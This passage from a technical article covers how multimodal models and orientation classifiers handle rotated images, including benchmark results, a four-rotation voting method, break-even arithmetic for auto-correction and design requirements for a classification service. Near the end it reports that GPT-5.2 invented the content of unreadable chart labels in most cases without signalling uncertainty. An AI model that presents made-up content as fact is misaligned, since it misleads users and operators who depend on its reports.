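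Captions, depth maps and object outlines did not consistently help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally helped with upside-down pictures, but a gain at 90° often came with a loss at 270°. Showing all four rotations side by side, with instructions to look for the upright one, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the two sideways rotations to 0.71 and 0.74.

### Voting across four turns

Niu and colleagues found a workaround that doesn't require the model to tell 90° from 270°. Their program rotates the input image by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the model estimates the rotation of each version separately. The program then subtracts the added rotation from each estimate and uses the most frequent result.

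Suppose that a picture arrives at 270°, and that the model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but calls everything sideways "90°".

| Turn added | Actual position | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | 270° |

Three of the four votes correctly give 270°, although the model misjudged the picture as it arrived. One version is always upright and another upside down, so two votes are reliable. If the model mistakes each sideways position for the other, the remaining two votes both give the opposite direction and the result is a tie.

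On the small set, voting raised GPT-4o's average over the four positions from 0.65 to 0.85. Its score at 270° rose from 0.21 to 0.86. With voting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.52 to 0.56 in every position, but without voting it had scored 0.95 on upright pictures. Voting would therefore give worse results to an operator whose pictures are mostly upright. It also takes four model calls per picture and assumes that pictures are rotated only by quarter turns.

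### Why training did not separate 90° from 270°

Niu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs from COCO and tested it on RotBench. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from almost zero to about 0.8. On the two sideways positions, its accuracy swung back and forth, rising for one as it fell for the other. The researchers suggest that training was caught between two local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment improves. A model that can't tell the two positions apart can still get half of the sideways pictures right by calling them all "90°" or all "270°".

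They also suspected that the vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into features, might not preserve the difference. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested this on four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They rotated a picture in steps of 1° and trained a linear model to predict the angle from the encoder's features. The average error was below 3°, so the features do contain the angle, spread over tens of thousands of values.

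The small error is evidence that the encoder is not the cause, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers trained a separate linear model for each picture and tested it on other angles of the same picture, so nearly every test angle was within a degree or two of a training angle. A language model needs a signal that works for pictures it has never seen, and this test did not check for one.

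Networks trained only to detect orientation provide better evidence. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) took the vision encoder from a multimodal model, added a small classifier and trained both on rotated documents. The resulting network correctly identified which of four orientations a document was in for 97% of English documents and 93% of documents in 11 Indian languages. Lines of text are a stronger clue to orientation than most photographs offer. Still, this type of encoder can evidently learn to tell orientations apart, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how the complete model uses or learns from the encoder's features.

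### Tests of newer models

Multimodal models have improved quickly since RotBench, but tests from 2026 show that they still do much worse on rotated images. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to describe charts from scientific papers and graded the descriptions from 0 to 100. Rotating the charts lowered GPT-5.2's grade from 91.6 to 70.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 90.2 to 72.0. The grades for rotated charts come from a subset of 100, but adding noise to the same subset made almost no difference, so the rotation seems to be responsible. The models left out information and attached labels to the wrong parts of the chart.

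In a small test in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given two views of an object that differed by a 15° turn. It identified the direction correctly only when the object had turned to the right. For clockwise and anticlockwise turns in the image plane, it gave unrelated answers such as "up".

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models short strings and asked what each string would read after a half turn, without showing it turned. For example, "16" becomes "91". Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96% of the strings correctly in either position but correctly predicted the turned reading for only 2%, and the best of the nine models managed 6%. A program should therefore rotate the image itself and give the model the result, as the voting method does.

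These tests measure skills related to choosing among four orientations, but not that choice itself, and none includes the leading models of late 2026. An operator who wants to use a current model to check orientation should first test it on RotBench, whose large set takes 1,200 calls.

### When correction does more harm than good

As with chest X-rays, even an accurate orientation check can make a service worse if few of the uploaded pictures are rotated. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 uploads are rotated, and that the check is right for 95% of upright pictures and 95% of rotated ones. It corrects 950 of the 1,000 rotated pictures but wrongly rotates 4,950 of the 99,000 upright ones. The number of pictures in the wrong position rises from 1,000 to 5,000.

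If 30% of the uploads are rotated, as might happen with scans of old prints, the same check corrects 28,500 and wrongly turns 3,500 that were already upright. The number of wrongly oriented images falls from 30,000 to 5,000.

More generally, let p be the share of turned pictures, a the share of those that the check corrects, and f the share of upright pictures that it wrongly turns. If a wrong turn costs as much as a right one gains, correction pays only when

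p × a > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (a + f).

With a = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the break-even point is 5%. If a wrong turn is twice as bad as a missing correction, perhaps because users object more to damage, the break-even point rises to 9.5%.

These error rates are realistic. FoCal's preliminary upright test was right 95% of the time, and Shi and Gong measured similar rates for two freely available orientation classifiers. They also tested a gravity estimator, a network that estimates which direction is down in the scene. The last column of the table follows from the formula and assumes that all the turned pictures are sideways.

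| Check | Upright pictures wrongly turned | Sideways pictures corrected | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| check_orientation | 3% | 98% | 3.0% |
| deep-image-orientation-detection | 5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Gravity estimator | 0 of 407 | 97% | below about 0.8% |

With no errors in 407 pictures, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/407, or 0.7%, which gives the last figure. The pictures came from a limited number of scenes, and the estimator corrected only 15% of upside-down photographs. It is still the only one of the three likely to help a service where 1% of uploads are on their side.

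On sets of photographs that were all upright, the two orientation classifiers turned some the wrong way, which lowered the accuracy of all five reconstruction networks by 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Studies that rotate every test picture can't measure this harm. The correction for Google's Vision API, for instance, restored most of the labels, but nearly all the photographs in that test needed correcting. Goswami and colleagues spread their documents evenly over the orientations, so three quarters of the receipts in one test were turned. Correcting the receipts first raised the accuracy of docTR, a text-recognition program, from 16% to 63%.

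An operator can lower the break-even point by turning a picture only when the check is very confident. Suppose a stricter threshold corrects 70% of turned pictures and wrongly turns 0.1% of upright ones. If 1% of 100,000 pictures are turned, it corrects 700 and wrongly turns 99. It also helps to treat each source of uploads separately, since automatic correction may be worthwhile for a folder of scans but not for camera files with intact tags. In the holiday photographs, applying the tag spoiled 1 picture in 812, far fewer than either classifier would.

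The same formula applies to colour. If one upload in a thousand is accidentally a colour negative, a program that recognises 95% of them is worth running only if it wrongly inverts fewer than one normal picture in a thousand.

### Requirements for a general-purpose classifier

The service should keep the original file and store any correction as a separate instruction. With 4,950 wrong turns in 100,000 uploads, someone will want to undo one, and turning and resaving a JPEG usually loses some detail. If the classifier needs a fixed shape, the program also has to resize the turned picture without stretching it. Turning sideways photographs upright lowered the accuracy of one network tested by Shi and Gong from 0.80 to 0.66, because the network's loading code stretched every picture to the shape of the first.

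The program should also test each proposed correction by classifying the picture both as it arrived and after the turn. In the example where 1% of pictures are turned, the check flags 5,900 for correction, but only 950 (16%) need it. If the two labels agree for, say, 70% of the flagged pictures, the service can return those 4,130 labels without deciding which way up the pictures are, and only 1,770 remain in doubt. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since the classifier may make the same mistake twice, but it does show that the orientation made no difference to the label.

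For the remaining pictures, such as a handwritten 6 that might be a 9, the service needs a way to answer "unsure". The person who uploaded the picture can often resolve the uncertainty by choosing between the two versions. "Unsure" should be separate from "none of these labels", because an unsure result means the picture needs another look, while "none of these labels" means the list needs more labels.

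The service can't rely on the model to indicate when it is uncertain. When Oamen and colleagues blurred a chart label beyond recovery, GPT-5.2 made up its content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. The two models had described clear charts almost equally well. Confidence scores can also be unreliable. In the study by Shi and Gong, the two networks most affected by sideways photographs gave them lower confidence than upright ones in only 70% and 62% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The program can, however, measure disagreement between versions itself.

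Each answer should also include the list of labels the classifier used, because a picture rejected under one list may fit a label on another. When the list changes, the operator has to check it for near-synonyms and set the threshold again. The classifier shouldn't reject a picture for its unfamiliar style unless tests show that it fails on that style.

Those tests need separate results for each type of image the service receives, such as drawings, scans, negatives and aerial views. NegLabel's AUROC was 95% for unknown objects from other photograph collections but 54% for satellite pictures. If one upload in a hundred were a satellite picture, the overall figure would hardly reflect the poor result on them.
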